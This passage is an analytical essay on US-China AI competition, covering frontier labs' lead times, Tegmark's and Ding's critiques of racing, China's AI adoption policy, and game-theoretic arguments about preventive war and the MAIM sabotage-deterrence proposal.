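| GPT-5, August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 7 weeks |

These figures are rough. Claude Fable 5 is 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the table, while ProPakistani reported it one point ahead, and either difference is much smaller than the index's margin of error. Firms also finish models some time before releasing them, so the intervals between releases may differ from the real leads. Still, the figures suggest that the leading firm has a buffer of two to four months.

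A lead of a few months, or even weeks, can be useful for some purposes. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If another firm had released a similar model to everyone that week, attackers could have found the same bugs before they were fixed. But Anthropic's middle scenario requires solving a hard research problem, and a few months would be very little time for that.

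Countries have larger buffers than companies. Since 2023, Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would therefore put the American lead near the top of that range or above it. But no company can use the national lead alone, because if only the leading American firm stops, another passes it within months and the country hardly slows down. To use the seven months, all the American frontier developers would have to slow down together, as Amodei proposed in September 2026.

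### What it takes to stay in front

A firm that wants to keep even this small lead needs a great deal of compute. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). In 2024 and 2025, the most common limit on growth was the supply of electricity for data centres. By May 2026, chip production was becoming the tightest limit. AI companies wanted to expand faster than their suppliers could, so chips secured by one firm were unavailable to its rivals.

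Staying in the lead requires outside money. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, a figure that its representative Tarun Chhabra (2025) cited in testimony to the Senate. Investors who have paid for a lead will not want the company to give it up by pausing development, so outside funding makes a pause harder. OpenAI foresaw this kind of problem in its Charter, where it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest. It later described a cap on shareholders' returns as a way to avoid an incentive to "capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophic.

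Talented researchers tend to go where the most advanced AI is being built. In its good scenario for 2028, Anthropic expects the world's best researchers to keep doing so, which would help the leaders stay ahead. A public safety commitment can also help a company recruit people who might not otherwise work on advanced AI.

Governments are customers and can also hold back competitors. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract and formed partnerships with the data-analysis company Palantir, according to The Decoder, before it fell out with the Pentagon. Chhabra told senators that access to advanced chips mattered most in the contest with China, and criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly to preserve the American lead. A laboratory that persuades the government to tighten export controls gains time on its Chinese rivals without improving its own models.

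### Does a careful developer make the race worse?

Critics object that each "safe" laboratory adds another competitor to the race. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's *Core views* essay, Andy Matuschak complains that the essay doesn't discuss incentives. He argues that founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needs "extended justification". He also asks why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

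Anthropic's early history supports both sides. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it did not want to "kick off a race", and that the delay had "real commercial consequences". This shows that a laboratory can hold back a valuable product, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and the race began anyway. Anthropic later said in *Core views* that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in capabilities. Less than a year after publishing it, the company had the top model on Epoch AI's index.

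Defenders reply that the comparison should be with a world in which the careful firm never existed. If other companies would have advanced at nearly the same speed, Anthropic's presence adds safety research and does little harm. This reply is weaker if Anthropic's models push rivals to release earlier, or if its success attracts money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the firm. In the arithmetic above, a careful newcomer close to the front reduces everyone else's buffer unless the others can rely on it to slow down when they do, and its private intentions are not enough to give them that assurance.

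A leading company can also easily keep putting off slowing down. Each extra month at the front brings better models for research, more revenue and more influence, while the added danger from that month looks small, and the same is true the next month. The company may also lack clear evidence that it needs to slow down. Anthropic warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A company that finds out late that it cannot continue safely will have to ask for restraint from rivals it has spent years trying to beat.

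The best answer to this objection is to set the stopping conditions in advance. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards, and to have an outside organisation evaluate the models. This takes some of the decision away from people who would otherwise make it under pressure. But a company can change conditions it set for itself, as OpenAI's new principles show. The objection would be much weaker if someone other than the company could enforce the conditions.

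### Tegmark's reply to the entente

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the national version of the strategy. He argues that if the West scales up quickly to gain an advantage, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners to win. He calls this a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up ahead of its rival, but in this one both sides lose if either reaches AGI, because "we are closer to building AGI" than to knowing how to control it. Tegmark points out that Amodei and others who favour an entente accept that loss of control is possible, and disagree with him only in predicting that it will not happen to them.

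Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Each country would set national safety standards, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and allow any tool that met them. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. Tegmark compares this to the rule for nuclear reactors, which regulators require to have a meltdown risk below 0.0001 percent a year. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, without needing to trust each other, and later to press the rest of the world to follow.

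In a reply beneath the essay, a reader identifies the main disagreement as whether loss of control over AI is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would probably make dictatorship permanent may accept a considerable risk of losing control to prevent it, while someone who thinks the first AGI will escape control whoever builds it would see no benefit in an American victory.

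The comparison with drugs and aircraft also has a weakness. A country that bans an unsafe aircraft protects its passengers and gives up little, but a government that fears AGI less than Tegmark does may see a ban as giving up military superiority. Without an agreement, his plan would hold only if both governments were convinced that AGI is uncontrollable for now. Amodei's plan requires almost the opposite, that developers can achieve control in the time their lead gives them. That is hard with leads of two to four months between firms, and becomes easier only if the American firms slow down together.

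Tegmark also thinks the entente's supporters overestimate what they would win. Tool AI could speed up medical research, prevent road deaths and produce more goods with less effort. He doubts that AGI would add enough to justify the risk. If a beneficial form of AGI takes another couple of decades, he would rather wait and use tool AI in the meantime.

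## The case that wide use matters more than being first

Max Tegmark opposes building AGI for now because he thinks nobody knows how to control it. Other strategists doubt that building it first would bring lasting power, even if people knew how to control it. They expect the gains to go to the country that uses AI most widely in its factories, hospitals, offices and armed forces, whether or not it has the newest model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, developed the theory behind this view in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

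### Why the inventor may not gain most

Ding studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer. He defines them as technologies that keep improving, have uses in many industries and work well in combination with other inventions (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply by Ding). Older theories hold that a country rises by dominating a "leading sector", a fast-growing new industry such as chemicals, which Germany dominated in the late nineteenth century. Ding thinks these theories misidentify the source of growth, because a single industry is a small part of an economy, while a general-purpose technology can raise productivity in nearly all of it.

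Putting a new technology to wide use can take decades, because firms have to redesign their work around it and find people who know how to do that. By then, other countries have usually learned of the invention too. Using a technology across many industries also takes many competent engineers, while inventing it may need only a few brilliant researchers. Ding calls the education and training that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". In the First Industrial Revolution it included British mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, and in the computer age it meant degrees in computer science.

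Japan in the 1980s is a good test of the two theories because they predict different outcomes. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics, and by the late 1980s they made about half of the world's semiconductors. If leading sectors decided which countries rise, Japan should have overtaken the United States. It came fairly close in the first half of the 1990s, when its output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output reached 71 percent, but then it fell back.

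Ding's explanation is that computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, including the service industries, where Japan lagged. American universities had trained many software engineers who could adapt computers to ordinary businesses. The benefits were slow to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and the American productivity boom came only in the 1990s.

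David Kang, one of the reviewers, doubts that computers explain much of this. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, and he blames its later stagnation on governments that avoided economic reform. China has four times the American population, so Kang calculates that it could match total American output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size. The political scientist Michael Beckley measures power by multiplying total output by output per person, and by that measure Kang's hypothetical China would have only a quarter of the power of the United States.

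Kang's point about reform is harder to answer. A country that delays reform will probably also be slow to reorganise its firms around computers, so the two explanations overlap, and a single case cannot separate them. But Ding also tests his theory statistically on a larger group of countries.

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works best in hindsight, since it is hard to know in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can get some idea by counting how many fields mention a technology in their patents. Drezner also doubts that politicians will invest in something whose benefits take decades to appear. That would make the theory harder to act on, but not false.

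In the book, Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because China is behind in software engineering skills and in how much its businesses use digital technology. He thinks American officials worry too much about inventions leaking to China, and would harm their own country by turning away Chinese students who might become AI engineers there. But Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his argument mainly concerned economic competition and had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security.

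### Several races, several winners

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, reaches a similar conclusion about AI without relying on economic history. *The Myth of the AI Race*, his January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, argues that countries are competing in several areas rather than racing towards a single finishing line, as the White House suggests. They compete over models, computing infrastructure, whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and putting AI into robots, vehicles and weapons. An advantage in one area, Kahl argues, does not automatically carry over to the others. He expects an "asymmetric" division in which American firms sell the most advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread cheaper, slightly older technology abroad and build AI into machines at home. He thinks the best American and Chinese models already differ only marginally at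 drafting text or running a customer-service chatbot.

Kahl does not tell the United States to stop competing at the frontier. In an earlier article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races with China, including races to innovate, to integrate AI into the economy, and to integrate it into national security organisations.

The technology executive Alvin Graylin, who is more critical of American policy, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Asia Society, 2026) that models are becoming a commodity. He says the latest Chinese models are within a few percent of the American leaders at about a tenth of the price. If everyone can buy a good model cheaply, the advantage goes to whoever puts it to better use. He applies this to armies too. A better model can't help American military planners until it is certified for national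 security use, which can take more than a year, and he cites reports that planners of the recent operations in Iran used a Claude model that was 20 months old.

Some of Graylin's evidence is weaker than it looks. He puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, while Epoch AI's average is seven months. He also cites China's lead in 66 of the 74 critical technologies that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks. But the institute ranks countries by influential research papers, which is a measure of innovation, and Ding's main warning is against using such measures to judge how well a country spreads technology. China's 54 percent share of the world's new industrial robots is better evidence, because the robots are at work in factories.

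Graylin compares the contest to a stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Two hunters who cooperate catch a stag that feeds both for a month. Either can catch a hare alone and eat for a week, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Counting a month as four weeks, hunting the stag yields more food on average only if the chance that the other hunter joins in is above one quarter. Graylin sees the United States as chasing the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by putting AI to practical use. He thinks both countries should focus on practical uses now and pursue superintelligence together later, once they understand the risks better.

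Graylin's stag hunt comparison assumes what it is meant to prove. A hunter cannot catch the stag alone, but an American company might well build superintelligence without Chinese help. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, building it alone would bring the largest reward. The comparison works if the stag is *safe* superintelligence and safety requires cooperation, or if rivals would copy the result so quickly that coming first brought little benefit. Graylin argues elsewhere in the essay that copying would be quick. He also accepts that the security side of the contest may be closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat.

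Most of these writers want the United States to put more effort into using AI. Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, wants it to build more power, revive manufacturing and help companies and workers use the technology. He warns that China might otherwise do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck. But a government can favour adoption and still be bad at it. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the two countries are heading in different directions but cautions that this contrast hides harder questions, such as how well each can spread technology and how deep its capital markets are.

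### What China is aiming for

If China cares mostly about using AI, the United States may be competing with a country that has a different goal. Considerable evidence in Chinese policy documents supports this reading, though not all of the documents do.

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is a bid for leadership, and people who believe China is racing often cite it. But the State Council measured progress mainly by the size of the AI industry, which it wanted to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030. It set no date for building AGI.

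The AI Plus initiative of August 2025 focuses much more on use. The State Council named six areas for it: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. These targets are ambitious, but it is unclear what counts towards them. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts as much as a redesigned production line, China could meet them without achieving much of the productivity gains Ding describes.

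The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues in this direction, with more than 50 mentions of AI and an "AI+" action plan, according to UnHerd (2026). Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that the plan makes "embodied AI", meaning robots and other physical systems, a major priority. It also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on semiconductors. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and that AGI is not their goal. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* draws the same conclusion from a panel in Davos, and compares the role China wants for AI to that of infrastructure like electricity or water.

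Wide use could also help China at the frontier. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how free, downloadable models make it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics and robots. Deployment there produces data from the physical world, which developers can use to improve the next models.

However, some evidence suggests that China is also pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese term can mean either AGI or simply AI with many uses. The heads of leading Chinese companies have been much clearer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief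 executive, called AGI the company's main goal in early 2025, and that September described it as a step towards superintelligence.

Liang's complaint about chips suggests that China might be racing if it could. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. He thinks Chinese developers work so hard on efficiency largely because they lack chips and capital. Many use "mixture of experts" designs, which need less computing power because they run only part of a model for each piece of text. Even the release of free models may have little to do with national strategy. Graylin attributes it to commercial competition, saying that Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud services, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models.

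China's response when it can buy more chips is one test of whether a shortage is holding it back. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, then the company's second most powerful AI chip. Beijing made Chinese companies ask permission to buy it, and Graylin took later remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to mean that none had been sold. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably have taken the chips. But Beijing may have been protecting its own chipmakers so that China could compete later without depending on Nvidia, which would fit a long race as well as a policy of wide use.

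There is fairly strong evidence that the Chinese government has put adoption first and has not announced a national programme to build AGI. There is also strong evidence that some Chinese laboratories want AGI and would train larger models if they had the chips. The claim that Beijing would hold back even with plenty of chips has much weaker support. Public documents cannot show what a government would do in circumstances it has not faced, and a secret project would not appear in them.

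According to Chan, Chinese manufacturers want to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. How China uses those chips may show whether it meant what it said about adoption. If most of them go to running applications in factories and offices, it probably did. If the government reserves most of them for a few enormous training runs, a chip shortage was probably what had kept it from attempting such runs earlier.

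### How talk of a race could start one

In 2018 two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, in which they separated the dangers of a real race from the dangers of talking about one. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race for superintelligence, and that American belief in one could help to bring it about. The process would go roughly like this:

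1. Officials and companies in one country say that a rival is racing to build decisive AI.
2. Their government concludes that any restraint would hand the rival the lead, so it cuts regulation, funds faster development and restricts the rival's access to technology.
3. The rival's government cannot be sure what this is for. It sees an attempt to hold it down, and speeds up its own programme.
4. The first country treats the faster programme as proof that the rival was racing all along.

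This is a version of the security dilemma, and the idea has supporters in both countries. In Foreign Affairs (2019), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that the perception of a race was a greater danger than falling behind, because it would push everyone to rush out unsafe systems. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná says that race stories can become "performative", meaning that if both sides believe them, speeding up is the rational response for each. Chinese state media have an interest in criticising American export controls, but that does not make the reasoning wrong.

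The first two steps are easy to find in American politics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies pressing the China argument in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings to win military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* suggests that AI laboratories may have adopted the language of great-power competition partly to avoid regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that Trump cancelled basic safety reporting rules for AI companies at the start of his second term, six months before his administration published the *AI Action Plan*.

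The third step has happened in chips. Chan says the American controls of 2022 and 2023 sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese government and made self-sufficiency in semiconductors a priority. However, China was reacting to the controls, not to speeches about a race, and it had already announced ambitious plans for its chip industry in 2014. It responded by building up that industry, and it has no comparable public programme for AGI. The evidence shows that American actions can speed up Chinese technology policy, but not yet that talk of a race has made China race for superintelligence.

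Those who favour competition reply that a government must prepare for what a rival could do, whatever the rival says it wants. A new leader can change a country's aims in a week, while a chip industry takes many years to build. China's adoption policy also gives it engineers, data centres and power stations that it could later use for a frontier project. Sullivan and Feldman raise the possibility that China is concentrating on adoption and occasionally producing a large model to encourage the United States to spend its effort on the frontier. An American government cannot easily tell whether that is happening. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for China and the United States, so wide use without a frontier model is a sensible strategy only for everyone else.

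This reply is a good reason to watch China's chip supply, protect American laboratories from theft and keep the ability to speed up. It is a weaker reason to develop AI as fast as possible today, because a government can do all three without abandoning safety rules. However, the Chinese government may see these preparations as racing.

### When being first would matter more

The argument for wide use holds only if followers can get good enough models before the leader can turn its advantage into power. It could fail if AI speeds up AI research enough that the best models improve much faster than followers can copy them.

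A simple calculation shows how fast that would have to be. Suppose that a country's gain from AI equals the share of its economy that uses AI multiplied by how useful the models are there. If, to use invented figures, the leader uses AI in 20 percent of its economy and the follower in 50 percent, the leader gains more only if its models are over 2.5 times as useful. If the usefulness of the best models doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's models 2^(*L*/*d*) times as useful as the follower's. With a seven-month lead and a doubling time of two years, they are only about 1.2 times as useful, and the follower gains about twice as much. For the leader to gain more with the same lead, the doubling time would have to be below about 5.3 months. A model's test scores can also improve faster than its usefulness to a factory. A feedback loop would still help the leader by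 shortening the doubling time and perhaps by lengthening the lead.

The history behind Ding's theory may also be a weaker guide to AI. Earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them, which gave an advantage to countries with many engineers. In their review of Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI systems could do the engineering needed to install AI in a bank or a steelworks, the number of trained people would matter less, and the country with the best models might also be the fastest to put them to use.

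Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, accepts that self-improving AI could produce a breakthrough that lets one country dominate. He thinks this unlikely, partly because Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Graylin adds that an American superintelligence would still need testing before the armed forces could rely on it, and rivals might catch up in that time, so the United States could exploit its lead only by attacking China with an untested system. But four years would be a very long time if a lead of months were decisive, and Graylin's point holds only if testing takes longer than the lead lasts.

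## The case for deterring anyone from winning, and the danger of war

The leader Graylin describes would have to attack before its advantage faded. A country that expects to fall behind can have a stronger reason to attack while the two sides are roughly equal, because waiting would leave it at its rival's mercy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would tolerate a rival's bid for AI dominance. They want to turn this danger into a deterrent, in which each side can sabotage the other's attempt and both know it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

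### Why a rising power cannot buy off its rival

War is destructive, so some settlement nearly always exists that would leave both sides better off than fighting. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon argued that states sometimes fail to reach one partly because of the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise to be generous later, but once it is strong it can gain by breaking the promise, and no court can stop it. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but they know the guarantee would be worthless.

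According to the general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), war follows when power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the prize after each side receives what it could secure by fighting.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 each year, and each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9). Payoffs are yearly averages, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 1. A war gives the winner the whole prize forever and lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, the equivalent of losing one year's prize. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5, but a war next year or later with probability 0.1.

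- Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40 to the declining state.
- If it waits, the most it can receive this year is the whole prize, which adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.10.
- From next year the rising state could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 by fighting and will accept no less. At most 0.20 a year remains for the declining state, which adds 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18.
- Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.28.

The declining state attacks even though a permanent even split would give each side 0.50, more than the 0.40 each expects from war. The rising state might sincerely offer that split today, but next year it could do better by fighting.

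The example assumes that each state acts as one person, that both know the odds and are sure the shift is coming, that they care only about average results, and that they can only fight or settle. Powell has war destroy a share of the prize instead of charging each side a fixed cost. If the share is a fifth, the figures become 0.40 and 0.35, and the declining state still attacks. Other changes matter more:

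| Assumption | Fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| War costs each side 0.1, and power shifts within a year | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| The same shift takes four equal yearly steps | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| War costs each side 0.2, now and later | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| War costs each side 0.2 now, but the rising state could later fight at no cost | 0.30 | 0.19 |

A slow shift is safer because the declining state can keep most of the prize for several years first. The risk of war therefore depends on how fast AI improves as well as how far. The last two rows roughly represent nuclear weapons, which favour waiting because they make war ruinous. This holds only while the declining state expects its weapons to keep working. If it believes a superintelligent rival will soon be able to disarm it safely, as Aschenbrenner predicts, it has a reason to act first.

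Fearon doubts that prediction. In his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not enable one state to conquer a nuclear-armed one, and that fear of coming second does not justify a preventive attack. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, because a leader who wrongly expects to be disarmed has the same incentive to attack as one who is right.

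The leading state might also attack, since a country that developed AGI first might want to stop others from developing it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, asks whether AGI could tempt states to fight to secure its advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

There are reasons to think neither kind of war is likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has seen one, and that an attack might not eliminate a rival's programme. It also suggests that a country is unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Mueller adds that China may be content to follow. If Beijing expects to copy American advances and put them to better use, it would rather steal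 from American laboratories than destroy them.

### How mutual sabotage is supposed to keep the peace

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that considers trying to build superintelligence expects its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds, so it has little reason to start.

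The threat covers both projects that succeed and projects that go wrong. A leader that controls its superintelligence can dominate its rivals, and one that loses control may endanger them as well as itself. The TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* imagines the United States in second place, with Beijing about to pull out of reach, and asks how Washington might reasonably respond.

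They describe a ladder of responses, from the least to the most dangerous:

1. Espionage, to find out how far the rival has got.
2. Covert sabotage that slows or spoils the development of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the systems that support them.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Threats of wider hostilities.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the basic conditions for this kind of deterrence already exist, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage. To keep deterrence stable, it recommends that states tell each other how they would escalate, so that a cyberattack on a data centre is not mistaken for the start of a general war. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside to distinguish ordinary business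 from a bid for superintelligence.

MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, and developers would protect their model weights and build in safeguards against misuse. The third, competitiveness, includes bringing AI and drones into the armed forces and making more chips at home, because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. Under this strategy, the United States would compete hard in the economy and in ordinary military power but give up trying to get superintelligence alone. The paper criticises the idea of an American Manhattan Project for AGI because China would notice it and respond.

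Research on preventive war gives MAIM some support. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, by the political scientist Nuno Monteiro, summarises his work with Alexandre Debs on states that deliberately invest in military strength. If a rival could see such an investment perfectly, it would attack to stop a large and rapid shift in power. The state expects this and doesn't invest, so there is no war. War can happen only if the rival is unsure whether the state is investing.

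Debs and Monteiro also suggest where the proposal could fail. They accept that large, rapid shifts in power caused by economic growth can produce preventive war without any such uncertainty, although they consider these shifts rare. AI could shift power through either a deliberate state project or economic growth. A government can decline to launch a superintelligence project, as it can decline to build a bomb. But if private companies approach superintelligence by making better products, there may be no single decision to deter, and stopping the shift would mean giving up an important industry.

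Sabotage changes the earlier arithmetic by giving the declining state an alternative to war and waiting. If it preserves an even split, it is worth 0.50 minus the expected losses from sabotage, including retaliation, so it beats war if those losses are below 0.10. If a failed attempt leaves the saboteur with the 0.28 it would get by waiting, sabotage must succeed more than about 55 percent of the time to beat war, even without those losses.

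### Where critics think it breaks down

Critics differ over whether to repair MAIM or replace it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, agrees with the paper that states will not stay passive. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that MAIM's red lines are unclear, that nobody can monitor them, and that sabotage may fail to stop progress. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers in September 2025.

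Red lines are difficult to apply to AI because nothing like a nuclear test shows that a country has crossed one. The most obvious candidate for a red line, the automation of AI research, happens gradually. An American firm could automate enough of its research to alarm the Chinese government without anyone in the US government having decided that it should.

A vague red line can still deter. Mueller notes that an opponent can safely go right up to a precise line, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. Leaders also dislike committing themselves to retaliate, and in the past decade both American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out explicit threats. But vagueness works best against governments deciding whether to take a risk, and it does much less to restrain a company that doesn't know it is taking one. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, would tie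 threats to defined safety and security standards. He distinguishes military pressure on a state that has broken those standards from a pre-emptive strike, which becomes more likely when no standards exist.

Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and colleagues argued that powerful states might lack the foresight to consider drastic measures in time. Writing in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, even when little is at stake. They also expect Chinese analysts to be as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. This is convincing for the lower steps of the escalation ladder. An agency can prepare an attack on its own initiative, but a president or party leader has to decide whether to bomb a data centre, and that leader may think superintelligence is science fiction.

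Even an alert government may not know what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model, or whether researchers have found a method that needs far fewer chips. A government could therefore miss the signs and act too late, or attack because it saw signs that weren't there.

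In the worked example, a false alarm could easily start a war. Suppose the declining state thinks its rival may be close to a breakthrough, in which case waiting is worth 0.28, and that otherwise the even split will continue. It does better by attacking once it puts the chance that the rival is close above about 45 percent, so it would sometimes attack even when it thought the rival was probably not close.

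In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps considers this period of uncertainty before AGI the main source of danger. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would end the uncertainty sooner. But clearer information can also make war more likely. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 because it had become surer of Hitler's aims. If China could see plainly that an American company was months from superintelligence, it would have more reason to attack.

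Dispersed or protected facilities make sabotage harder. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises the objections of MAIM's critics at RAND, who point to the hundreds of possible targets. A damaged data centre can also be rebuilt, and researchers keep what they have learned. Mueller, however, argues that an attacker can choose the weakest point, so a defence with gaps may be worth little. Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a project than to stop it, and a saboteur might need to keep attacking for years.

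*Against racing to AGI*, which is sympathetic to deterrence, warns that if projects become resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A defender of MAIM can answer that moving a country's computing underground would take years and be visible to satellites, so rivals would have time to object. But the declining state would want to strike before the protection was complete. This is the commitment problem again, caused by underground computing rather than superintelligence.

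The dispute about escalation has partly been about blame. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues called the threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act. They may be right about who started it, but a government whose data centres have been attacked will probably not agree, and MAIM depends on how that government responds.

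Mueller thinks American and Chinese nuclear weapons would discourage a large attack on either country's AI industry. Attacks below some uncertain threshold would carry little risk of a nuclear response, and threats of retaliation might not deter an attacker that could hide its identity. Attacks small enough to hide also tend to do less damage. This is a problem for MAIM because the steps on its escalation ladder that might stop a determined state are also the most likely to start a war.

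Vulnerable data centres could also give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Powell shows that a large enough first-strike advantage leads to war in the same way as a shift in power, because a side that waits gives the advantage to the other. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, his formula implies that patient states can't keep the peace once striking first instead of second raises the chance of victory by more than 25 percentage points. Nobody knows whether an attack on AI facilities could have such a large effect, though it could if armies came to depend on a few data centres in wartime.

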